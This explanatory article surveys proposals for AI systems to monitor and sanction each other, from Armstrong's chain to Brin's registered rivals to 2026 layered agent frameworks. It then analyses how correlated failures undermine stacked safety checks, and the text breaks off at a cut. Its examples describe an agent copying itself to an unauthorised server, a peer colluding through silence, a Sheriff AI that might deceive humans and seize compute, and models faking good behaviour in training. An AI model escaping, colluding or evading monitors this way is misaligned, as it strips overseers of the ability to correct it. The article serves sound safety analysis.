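# AI systems enforcing constraints on each other: how the schemes work and where they fail

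## What mutual enforcement means and the problem it is meant to solve

In mutual enforcement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems detect, report, stop or punish each other's violations of the rules that apply to them. Computer scientists and other writers, including a novelist, have proposed it as a way to keep advanced AI safe once people can no longer do all the guarding. Some versions impose many rules and barriers on every system and rely on the other systems to enforce them.

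### Guards who cannot keep up

Supervision works as long as the supervisor can follow what the machine is doing. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed ideas for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. They point out that people who lock up such a system have to guard a machine that may be far more intelligent than they are. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace this worry to the mathematician I. J. Good.

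AI systems can be hard to supervise because of their speed and number, as well as their intelligence. Even a simple, narrow system can do harm before anyone has a chance to react. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions. When many parties release agents into the same marketplace or social network, nobody runs the whole system, and it is hard to give each agent its own monitor. The paper proposes delegating supervision to the other agents.

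David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, made the case more bluntly in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* in 2023. Soon, Brin wrote, "only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs" that cheat or lie. Brin also thought the arrangement could keep working in the longer term, because AI guards might improve along with the systems they monitor, while human regulators would stay roughly as clever as they are now.

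### Constraints, misalignment and escape

A *constraint* is a rule or barrier that limits what an AI system may or can do. An *external constraint* comes from outside the system. The obvious example is isolation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy list others: wiping a system's memory after each job, mixing test questions with known answers in with the real ones, or leaving something tempting in a place the system may not enter. An *internal constraint* lies in the system's own goals or design. A firewall that blocks a system from copying itself to another computer is an external constraint. If the system could copy itself but doesn't because nothing in its goals favours doing so, the constraint is internal. The two kinds overlap a little, since designers can build a system to be easier to control from outside.

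The philosopher David Chalmers described a problem with external constraints. A perfectly sealed box would stop people from even observing the AI inside it, and an AI that nobody can observe is useless. Some information has to come out, and that information affects people. Designers therefore tend to stack several constraints or checks, called *layers*, so that a violation must get past each one. An AI system that watches another can serve as an additional layer.

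A system is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its designers intended. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI that only answers questions and has the goal of answering as many as possible as fast as possible. It might manipulate people into asking it very simple questions, because its designers wanted useful answers but specified a different goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, distinguishes two causes of misalignment. In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand their own code, so the system does not work as they think. In a philosophical failure, the system works as they think, but they were trying to build the wrong thing.

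Sotala and Yampolskiy use an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain why a misaligned system might resist constraints. Having more resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal. A system with an odd but harmless-looking goal may therefore have a reason to resist whatever limits its resources or allows people to switch it off.

Most pushing of this kind would be only a violation. An *escape* is worse, because the system acts outside its constraints in a way that its overseers can no longer correct. If an agent opens a folder that it has no permission to read, and staff withdraw its access the next morning, that is a violation. If by morning the agent is running on computers that the staff can neither reach nor identify, it has escaped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios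 in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. On its account, a system needs both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) widens the term further, arguing that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient. Guards of any kind are meant to prevent escape, the narrower idea.

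### The scheme in five steps

Proposals for mutual enforcement vary, but a generic version goes like this:

1. People set the rules, in a form that the AI systems can apply.
2. Peers observe. A *peer* is another AI system in the same scheme, of roughly comparable ability.
3. A peer that notices a violation reports it, or steps in to stop it. An AI system is an *enforcer* at the moment when it is watching or sanctioning another.
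4. A *sanction* follows, that is, a cost to the violator.
5. Other systems, and perhaps people, watch the enforcers.

An electricity company might run its network with twelve AI agents from several developers. One forecasts demand, another buys power and pays the bills, and a third schedules repairs. The company forbids its agents to run on any computer outside a registered list, because its staff can shut down only those machines. During a stormy week, the repair agent falls behind, so it rents a server from an outside firm and starts a second copy of itself there.

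The buying agent finds a small invoice that matches no order (step 2). It has to work out whether the invoice indicates a violation, so it asks the repair agent, gets a vague answer, and files a report with the invoice attached (step 3). It could also have intervened by blocking the payment.

Two other agents compare the rented server with the registered list and confirm the breach. The rest of the group then turns down all the repair agent's requests except those about urgent faults, and the repair agent loses its permission to spend money until the outside copy is gone (step 4). Three of the peers then review how everyone behaved (step 5). They record the buying agent's accurate report in its favour. They also discover that the forecasting agent had exchanged data with the outside copy for two days without telling anyone, so it now faces a sanction too.

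The forecasting agent's silence is a mild case of *collusion*, which is cooperation among AI systems that defeats the purpose of the scheme. Silently tolerating violations counts as collusion even if the systems never plotted together. The rented server was a violation that could have become an escape if the copy had moved on to machines nobody at the company knew about.

Proposals fill in the steps differently. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal design for AI agents, an agent that observes a breach reports it, but the violator faces no consequences until the breach is verified. Each agent that deals with the violator then reduces the violator's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it once the violator has put things right. Ye and Steinhardt begin with a much cruder scheme, in which a single report permanently removes an agent.

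Ye and Steinhardt's notation helps to show what can go wrong between steps 2 and 4. Let $\tau$ be the record of what an agent did, and let $V(\tau)$ equal 1 if that record violates the rules and 0 if it does not. Ideally, an agent would be sanctioned exactly when $V(\tau) = 1$. In the crude mechanism, it is sanctioned exactly when somebody reports it, and the sanction is that it drops out and all its later rewards are zero. An agent can therefore escape sanction for breaking a rule if nobody reports it, or be sanctioned for a violation it did not commit. Verifying reports makes the second error less likely but does not help with the first, because there is no report to verify. Step 5 addresses both errors, since it can identify enforcers that kept quiet and enforcers that accused the innocent. To deal with false accusers, their better mechanisms keep a running estimate of how reliable each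 agent has been.

### How this differs from a single monitor

Many AI systems already monitor other AI systems without mutual enforcement. A software company might have one model read the logs of its coding agents and pass suspicious cases to staff, who decide what to do. The agents do not monitor that model in return. The monitor is often a weaker model that people trust more than the one it is watching. Ye and Steinhardt describe this as the typical arrangement in "AI control", a line of research that designs safeguards for models that may be misaligned.

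Under mutual enforcement, each AI system both monitors others and is monitored by them. The electricity company's buying agent can enforce the rules on other systems one day and be reported by one of them the next. Sanctions can also take effect before a person has reviewed the case, which is a main reason to use the scheme if the problem is that people are slow.

The larger difference is in what people have to trust. With a single monitor, they rely heavily on one system, but they know which one it is and can test it at length. A mutual scheme requires enough of its members to be trustworthy, but no one has to identify those members beforehand.

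Some cases fall in between. A company that adds a second monitor to check the first has moved partway towards a mutual scheme, and a mutual scheme in which staff can overturn any sanction keeps part of the older arrangement.

### "AGI enforcement" in the literature

Sotala and Yampolskiy named the idea "AGI enforcement". Their survey sorts responses to the risks of AGI into action by society, external constraints and internal constraints, and it lists several enforcement proposals under external constraints. Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain of systems running from humans up to a superintelligence, with each link checking the slightly more capable one above it. J. Storrs Hall expected a great variety of AGIs, among which the well-designed ones would keep the unsafe ones in check. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that police each other.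 Only the last two proposals are mutual enforcement in the full sense, because the checking in Armstrong's chain runs only upward.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same point elsewhere in the survey, in response to proposals to fit AGIs into human society through law, property and trade. They argue that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, so something has to constrain them, and that "the enforcement could not be left to just humans or narrow AIs", even if progress were gradual. They also report Carl Shulman's suggestion that machines could inspect compliance with treaties between states. Such an inspector could have access to everything and still keep a country's secrets if it could communicate only violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy list enforcement among the external constraints but end up treating it as a variant of the internal ones, since it relies on the enforcers' own values.

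The writers in that survey mostly had in mind a future system that might seize power. Recent work deals with language-model agents like those companies already use, and with much smaller offences. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents sell products on social media, compete as chatbots or share a fishing ground, and a typical violation is a made-up claim about a product. The word "violation" covers both false advertising and a bid for power, so applying a finding about the first to the second requires further argument.

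### Rivals as checks on each other

The political model for mutual enforcement is much older. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu observed that everyone who holds power is apt to abuse it, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". The body that makes the laws should not also carry them out or judge cases under them. Forty years later *The Federalist 51*, an essay probably by James Madison, defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds. Madison thought that dividing power on paper was not enough, and that the people in each department also needed the legal means and a personal reason to resist the others. In his words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The scheme is attractive because it does not depend on good character, since rival interests make up for what Madison called "the defect of better motives".

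Mutual enforcement appeals to people who do not know how to give an AI system reliably good goals. Brin's WIRED essay models it on courts, markets and science, where rivals expose each other's cheating. Under his proposal, AI systems would earn memory or processing power for denouncing peers that misbehave. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies the separation of powers to economies of AI agents, with institutions that can freeze one agent's task while the others carry on.

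Madison also wrote of "external" and "internal" controls, but his internal controls seem to be the checks that parts of a government place on each other. AI safety researchers would call those checks external constraints, because they do not change what any one official wants.

Madison also attached conditions to the model. Each department should have a will of its own, with as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and as little dependence as possible on them for pay. Its means of defence should match the danger of attack. Where one branch was bound to be strongest, as the legislature was in a republic, he wanted to divide it. Brin similarly calls for separate AI individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength". But Madison saw rivalry between departments as an auxiliary precaution, and the government's dependence on the people as the main control. Brin wants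 people to go on having a say in what counts as bad behaviour, but he expects rivalry between AIs to restrain them once people can no longer keep up.

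## The main designs and how each is meant to work

David Brin wants AI systems of roughly equal strength to watch each other. Other writers would rank the systems by ability, ration their computing power, or leave much of the watching to institutions. They also disagree about whether a violator should lose its trading partners, its registration or its existence.

### Armstrong's chain

In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) assumed that AI systems would be able to improve themselves until they were far beyond anything people can imagine. People could not check such a system directly, but a chain of intermediate systems could connect them to it.

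Suppose a chain has four AI systems, A to D, in rising order of ability. People check A, A checks B, B checks C, and C checks D. If C reports that D is untrustworthy, the warning passes down through B and A to people who could never have followed D's reasoning themselves. *AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, says the chain should then gather diagnostic information before people start again from scratch. They also start again if D declares itself untrustworthy, or if it passes every check and still behaves badly. Starting again means replacing the whole chain, and the new one has to begin with a system simple enough for people to understand.

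Besides restarting the chain, people in Armstrong's plan decide whether they could accept the probable consequences of adopting a particular moral system. The top system works out those consequences for them. Armstrong thought this suited human abilities, because people are often clueless about the consequences of a decision but good at judging them once somebody has spelled them out. He called the procedure "political" because the result depends on choices that people make along the way, and "imperfect" because it aims for a very good and non-lethal outcome, which need not be the best one.

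The chain would be slow because each system can be only a little better than the one before, which must be able to understand it, and because every restart adds more time. Armstrong also expected the outcome to fall far short of the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. If a system reports that the chain is holding it back too much, people have to choose between stopping there and accepting an AI they cannot trust.

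In his paper, Armstrong listed ways it could be wrong and asked readers to add more. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he admitted that communication along the chain might break down and that a system might misjudge a smarter one. They add that people would first need a trustworthy system at the bottom of the chain. If the chain can stop people from shutting it down, people can only negotiate with it. TerminalAwareness and colleagues write that "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks without anyone noticing.

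### A society of equals

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the book *Beyond AI*, Hall did not expect anyone to be in charge of such an orderly process. Armies and corporations would build much of the most advanced AI for their own purposes, producing a wide variety of systems with different goals, some with no conscience at all. Hall wanted to know how such a mixture could settle into a stable moral community.

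Hall's answer drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments between computer programs. The programs met repeatedly in pairs, and each time a program could gain by cheating a partner that cooperated. One program, called tit-for-tat, did well by cooperating at first and then copying its partner's last move. Hall thought AIs could do the same thing more reliably and on a larger scale, because they could keep track of far more individuals than people can, and in more detail. The AIs would all watch each other, and when one cheated, the honest ones would stop dealing with it and deal with each other instead.

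Hall also wanted collective arrangements like police forces. A thirst for revenge deters wrongdoers because they know the victim will pursue them no matter what, but the pursuit takes a lot of resources and is often dangerous. A police force can deter wrongdoers without victims having to seek revenge.

Hall wanted the AIs to be somewhat selfish, because a creature with no self-interest has nothing it minds losing and is hard to punish. Self-interest gives the community "both a carrot and a stick". An AI with no natural limit to its life would also have to keep its crimes hidden forever to escape punishment.

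Shunning works only if the cheater has something to lose by it. In a later post for the Foresight Institute, which studies future technologies, Hall said he was relying on the benefits of civilisation being so great that AIs would have "no other rational choice" than to take part. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, had objected to a similar argument by Brin, saying that many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join a society. Hall agreed that they might not care, but doubted that it made much difference.

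An example in Hall's chapter shows how much a member might lose if excluded from trade. One worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while a slower neighbour can make one of either. The fast worker makes widgets for eight hours, the slow one makes doohickeys for eight hours, and they swap twelve widgets for eight doohickeys. Without trading, the fast worker would need an extra half hour to end up with the same goods, and the slow one an extra four hours. Hall uses this to argue, correctly, that powerful AIs would still gain by trading with people. But the fast worker would lose much less if the trade stopped, so exclusion may be a mild sanction for the strongest members.

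Hall saw a related danger that AIs could differ in ability far more than people do, and that those with an early lead might use it to acquire resources, which could remove the pressure to cooperate. He took some comfort in expecting a full decade between the first general, self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers" and not programmers. His prediction about programming has failed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, identify software engineering as a field where AI agents do unusually well, since a program can check the results and errors show up quickly.

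Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's 2012 version assumes more agreement among the AGIs, which have roughly similar ethics as well as roughly equal power. If one goes "off the rails", the others correct it, which Goertzel and Pitt compared to an immune response. They took the idea from Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a population of equally powerful agents might be safer than a single one. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt also suggested a network of AGIs that would monitor the world and stop any other AGI from suddenly gaining too much power.

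The members would watch each other partly by looking inside each other's minds. Goertzel and Pitt thought this would be easiest if AGIs stored their knowledge as explicit logical statements in a shared vocabulary, as in Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in a form computers can use. However, most AGI researchers doubted that a purely explicit system could become an advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing power. Goertzel and Pitt's own system, OpenCog, combined explicit knowledge with parts that resembled neural networks. They had designed a way for one copy of OpenCog to translate its thoughts for another but had not yet built it.

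People would teach these AGIs ethics and stay closely involved while the systems modified themselves. But Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a society of AGIs is no protection if one member's intelligence rises sharply while its ethics change, because the others would be powerless by the time they reacted. They hoped that a single member would find it hard to seize the resources that the rest could use against it. They pointed to file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, where each participant's software guards against users who take without giving, and which stay healthy as long as most participants follow the original design. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a network of AGIs might stop a takeoff that people would miss, but still be too slow to stop a more sophisticated one.

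### Brin's registered rivals

Shunning a cheater also requires the others to recognise it next time. This is harder with software than with people, because a program can copy itself, split up or merge with another. Brin therefore begins with identity. In his WIRED essay, he rejects three common pictures of future AI: a few companies and governments control it, it spreads everywhere in endless copies, or it merges into a single giant mind. None of these leaves separate individuals who could hold each other to account.

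Brin proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability that wants others to trust it should keep a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of computer hardware, though most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere. A customer or a rival could query the kernel to confirm that they are dealing with a registered individual. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. Brin prefers hardware to an identity code because AIs may learn to forge codes. He also considers a blockchain, a shared ledger that is meant to be very hard to falsify, but worries that its security rests on theories that AIs might outgrow.

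An AI earns a reward for reporting a peer's misbehaviour. Nobody has to define every kind of misbehaviour in advance. Some form of due process follows, which Brin declines to design. An AI can lose its kernel through a legal ruling, or because the owner of the computer disowns it. It then has to find another trusted host or offer a revised version of itself that looks like an improvement. If it does neither, people, institutions and other AIs treat it as an outlaw and refuse to do business with it. Brin expects such a boycott to spread much faster than a parliament or an agency could act.

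This only works while the rivals remain comparable in strength. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, a blog post that accompanied the essay, Brin (2023) suggested maintaining that balance by giving an AI that grew larger and smarter while behaving well the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. A successful AI would get offspring instead of dominance, although Brin admitted that this part "could be tricky". He also agreed with a reader who thought that competition between AIs might turn into an arms race and would need rules and referees.

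Brin hopes that very intelligent AIs will see the advantages of the system for themselves. Brin (2026) later added, in *contemplating artificial intelligence*, that AIs looking out at an apparently empty universe may conclude that most civilisations concentrated power, stagnated and died out, and so may want to try something else. He expects some AIs to cheat, and he ends the WIRED essay by admitting "I don't know that it will work", though he thinks nothing else can.

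### A posse with a temporary sheriff

*Trustworthy Computing*, part of a 2018 series on the online forum LessWrong, describes AIs that agree to limit how fast they improve themselves. They form a "posse" and join forces against any AI that breaks the agreement or never accepted it. The aim is to make defection a losing strategy. In the main example, the posse has twenty members, and the gap between the strongest and the weakest is small. Four kinds of program do the work:

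- The Gateway hands out access to the posse's computers according to rules that the members and humanity have agreed. It needs no great intelligence.
- Each member has its own Monitor, which reads that member's inner workings and checks them against the agreed standards.
- The Watcher looks for AI activity on computers that the Gateway does not control. It is a full AI and has a Monitor too.
- A Sheriff starts up only in an emergency, to deal with a particular offender.

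When a new AI wants to join, everyone, including the newcomer, can read the code of its Monitor. Once they all agree the code is right, each sends the Gateway a digitally signed message approving that exact program. The newcomer then writes a version of itself that the Monitor can read, and the Gateway runs this version only after the Monitor has confirmed it complies. Each Monitor has a limited life, and a more capable one takes over just before it expires so that the checks can keep up as the member improves.

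A Monitor can raise an alarm when its member stops complying, and the Watcher can raise one when it spots a new AI elsewhere. The Gateway then moves computing power to a Sheriff, which investigates, proposes a solution, gets the posse's approval and carries it out. If the offender is seizing resources and improving itself as fast as it can, the Sheriff must destroy it. The Sheriff may improve itself as well, and it should overtake the offender because it starts with more resources.

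By then the Sheriff may be too complex for the rest of the posse to understand. The post admits that the Sheriff could plausibly persuade humanity to hand over all of the posse's computing power, then kill the other AIs along with the rogue. "The hardest problem", according to the post, is building a Sheriff that will switch itself off when it has finished.

The author thinks this is still easier than building an AI to look after humanity indefinitely, because the Sheriff's task is short. An AI that plans for thousands of years has to get subtle questions about human values right. A Sheriff just has to realise, for example, that the posse would not want it to blow up the Earth to make sure the rogue is dead. The argument shows that the Sheriff could easily work out what the posse wants, but the design also requires the Sheriff to care about those wishes.

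The posse must also have enough computing power. Suppose its twenty members have equal computing power, one defects, and the other nineteen each lend the Sheriff 90 percent of theirs. The Sheriff then has about seventeen times as much as the rogue. But if the rogue discovers how to use computers a thousand times more efficiently, the Sheriff falls far behind. *Trustworthy Computing* acknowledges that the posse could not count on winning in that case, unless the Gateway controls all the computers the rogue runs on, or at least some that it cannot do without.

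People might ask the posse's members which other AIs seem most promising, and then change how much computing power each one gets. The plan is mainly meant to gain time. If a race to build the most powerful AI began before anyone had a perfect design, humanity could at least choose a champion from the posse. The proposal calls this humanity's "Plan B".

### Layered designs for populations of agents

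*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers the danger that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Checks on individual AIs could miss this "patchwork AGI". For instance, one agent might collect news and company filings for a financial report, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends, and a fourth coordinate the others and write the summary. As agents gradually combined more skills in this way, the network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing.

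Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents deal with each other, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The market layer builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which describes "sandbox" economies of AI agents that are more or less sealed off from the human one. They want strong insulation, with agents getting outside data only through approved channels and people checking payments, code and messages before these could affect the real world. Inside the market, agents would have reputations, and incentives would steer them away from harmful behaviour.

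Monitors would watch for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member can solve, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking trends as well as setting thresholds, since patchwork AGI might arrive gradually.

They think no single layer is likely to be enough, but that the layers together should be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated, so that a weakness in one does not usually come with a weakness in the next. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that the agents in a network may all be copies of one model, which could make this condition harder to meet.

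Several frameworks from 2026 add registration and suspension. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, a registry ties every agent to a legally accountable person or organisation, and an agent whose owner is unclear cannot register. This is meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence, but it can work only among registered agents. The framework also has tiered "circuit breakers", named after the rules that pause trading when a stock market falls sharply. An agent that keeps misbehaving faces graduated penalties and can lose its registration. The system checks agents' actions against written rules, so it does not need to interpret their reasoning. It does not make their messages to each other more readable.

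A population of agents can also break a rule even when each agent obeys every rule that applies to it. Twenty lending agents might each stay within their individual limits but together refuse far too many applicants from the same group. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes an architecture called ARIA for this kind of problem in finance. A monitor estimates statistics for the whole population of agents, and if they cross a threshold, ARIA reduces what the agents may do, step by step.

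ARIA depends on two explicit assumptions: all important actions pass through a checkpoint, and the collective rule is something the monitor can measure. The monitor must also be accurate and quick enough for ARIA to limit the agents before serious harm occurs. Even then, ARIA will cause delays, make the agents less useful to the business, and sometimes restrain agents that have done nothing wrong.

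*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes a framework that responds to an incident in four steps: classification, norm enforcement, a "political response", and economic sanctions. The framework can freeze one agent's task or, more severely, halt every agent in the system.

Peers do less of the policing in these schemes than in Hall's or Brin's. ARIA's monitor, for example, oversees the agents from above, much as an ordinary supervisor would.

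The power to suspend an agent depends on who runs the system. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. An organisation that governs all the agents, like the electricity company with its twelve agents, can act on its own. If several organisations share a platform, they need common rules, and none can control the whole system. On the open internet there is no central authority, so an organisation depends on public infrastructure and other people's cooperation.

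Registration is already entering policy. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a framework Singapore issued in January 2026 requires each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of which agent acted and on whose authority. A month later, the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents. In a related paper, NIST observed that organisations commonly run agents through generic accounts, without separate identities or controls to hold them accountable.

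### The designs compared

| Design | Structure | Sanction | Human role | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's chain | Each AI checks a slightly more capable one | People restart the whole chain | Check the first AI, judge the results of moral systems, restart if necessary | An AI can judge the trustworthiness of one slightly smarter than itself |
| Hall's society | Varied AIs keep track of each other and form honest groups | Honest AIs shun the cheater; police forces deter others | Give the first AIs good traits; trade with them later | Membership is too valuable for any rational AI to give up |
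| Goertzel and Pitt's community | Roughly equal AGIs with similar ethics inspect each other | The others correct or stop the deviant | Teach ethics and stay involved as AGIs modify themselves | No member becomes far more powerful before the others can react |
| Brin's registered rivals | Separate AIs of similar strength expose each other | Loss of registration, followed by a boycott | Help define bad behaviour; refuse to deal with unregistered AIs | Rewards lead AIs to denounce real misconduct, and no rival grows too strong |
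| *Trustworthy Computing* | A posse of near-equals uses Monitors, a Watcher and a temporary Sheriff | The Sheriff deals with the offender and may kill it | Help set the rules for sharing computing power; choose which AIs get more | The Sheriff can beat the rogue and will then switch itself off |
| Layered designs, 2025–2026 | Markets, registries and monitors surround a population of agents | Restrictions, frozen tasks, suspension or a general halt | Write the rules, answer for registered agents, approve risky outputs | The layers rarely fail together, and monitors act before serious harm occurs |

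## How much safety is gained by adding more constraints

Every design described so far has gaps, and designers usually respond by adding another barrier, an approach engineers call *defence in depth*. A nuclear power station, for example, has reliable everyday equipment, surveillance in case the equipment fails, and emergency plans in case the surveillance fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that AI safety needs the same approach because no known technique is dependable enough on its own to rule out a catastrophe. Measuring how much each extra barrier helps is harder, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody says what one is worth.

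### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the electricity company runs five checks on what its agents do, and each check misses one violation in ten. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that a miss by one check makes a miss by the next no more likely. If $p$ is the chance that a single layer misses a violation and $n$ is the number of layers, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$p^n.$$

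If five independent layers each fail 10 percent of the time, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. Several mediocre layers can therefore be safer than one very good one. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases.

But suppose all five of the company's checks read the same activity log, and the log is wrong 1 percent of the time. Let $c$ be the probability of a shared cause like this, which defeats every layer at once. A violation gets through if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and all the layers miss anyway:

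$$c + (1 - c)\,p^n.$$

With $c = 0.01$, the risk is about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than before. Adding a sixth check or halving the miss rate of all five would barely change it, but halving the log's error rate would halve it.

The company could easily overlook the problem if it tested its checks one at a time, because each would miss 10.9 percent of violations instead of 10 percent. The shared cause shows up clearly only when the company runs all the checks on the same violations and counts how many get past every one.

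In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, Jones separates two kinds of shared cause. In a common event failure, a single outside event such as a power cut disables several systems. In a common mode failure, systems fail in the same way for the same reason, such as a design defect or a recurring event, though perhaps at different times. Spare parts kept offline protect against the first kind but not the second. Similarly, a company could keep a spare monitor switched off in case of a power cut, but if the original misreads invoices, a copy of it will too.

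It is also hard to estimate $c$ before something goes wrong. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), the flow substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. CERN reassessed the danger and changed its protective measures, but the operators of an AI system may not get that chance after an escape.

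### Do real layers fail together?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often five checks on AI agents' actions fail together. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4 percent of the actions and one judge missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were independent, about 1.4 percent of the actions would have gotten past both, and 1.3 percent did. For two judges that each missed 10.5 percent, independent errors would have meant 1.1 percent getting past both, but 5.2 percent did.

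In Yang's count, all four judges together failed to stop 19 of the 560 actions, while the rules plus one judge failed to stop between 7 and 14, depending on the judge. These figures count an action referred to a human as not stopped. If a referral counts as a success, the four judges do better than most of the pairs.

Improving one layer may not improve the stack at all. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But groups of three judges plus the rules let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

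The rules missed 53 percent of the actions in an area they had not been written for. Yang found no detectable link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but did not prove that they were independent. No one in the experiment adapted to the checks, and Yang warns against relying on the results where someone might.

It is unclear how much of the judges' overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from cases that would be hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32 to 62 percent. In an experiment recounted in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

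Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven *alignment methods*, which are ways of building or training AI systems to behave as intended. They compared each method against seven conditions that might make it fail. Shared weaknesses matter for mutual enforcement because the enforcers depend on these methods too.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. A variant uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai think all three could fail under the same five conditions:

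- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

A developer that used all three methods would still be exposed to each of these risks. The two methods in which one AI supervises another could also fail if the AIs colluded.

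Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking, but this could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty. Collusion is not a problem for this method, but a model that had already learned to deceive might evade it. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both depend on training carrying over safely to new situations. So do all the other methods except "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain things and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would be tempted not to use it.

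These judgements are based on the literature. Dung and Mai call them "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the paper's table treats iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but its text says the method may be vulnerable to both. Dung and Mai also don't estimate how likely each condition is, so their comparison is useful for deciding where to look for shared causes, but not for calculating $c$.

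### When another guard makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed extra guards to its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) described three ways more guards might produce less security. The extra guard might be the insider who opens the door (common mode error), guards might leave the work to each other (social shirking), or managers might take bigger risks because they feel well protected (overcompensation). In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three, including common mode error.

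An AI monitor can also be an insider, because it needs access to the other agents' records and perhaps the power to block their actions. The table compares the two earlier cases with one in which each new layer has a 0.1 percent chance of opening a way past all the others. In all three cases, each layer misses 10 percent of violations.

| Number of layers | Risk if independent | Risk with a 1% shared cause | Risk if each layer adds a 0.1% chance of a way past all |
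|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

In the last column, the third layer is the last one worth adding. Ten layers are more than twice as risky as three.

Extra layers also block more legitimate work, because any single layer can stop an innocent action. If each layer wrongly blocks 5 percent of innocent actions and these errors are independent, five layers block 23 percent and ten block 40 percent. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that external constraints make an AGI less useful, so developers are less likely to adopt them universally. They favor cheap, ready-made confinement software, since a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have nothing else in place. But they worry that, like Sagan's overconfident managers, a team with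 such software might think it had done its duty.

### Repeated attempts and deliberate search

A risk of 1 in 100,000 sounds small, but it applies to each attempt. If $q$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of $m$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m.$$

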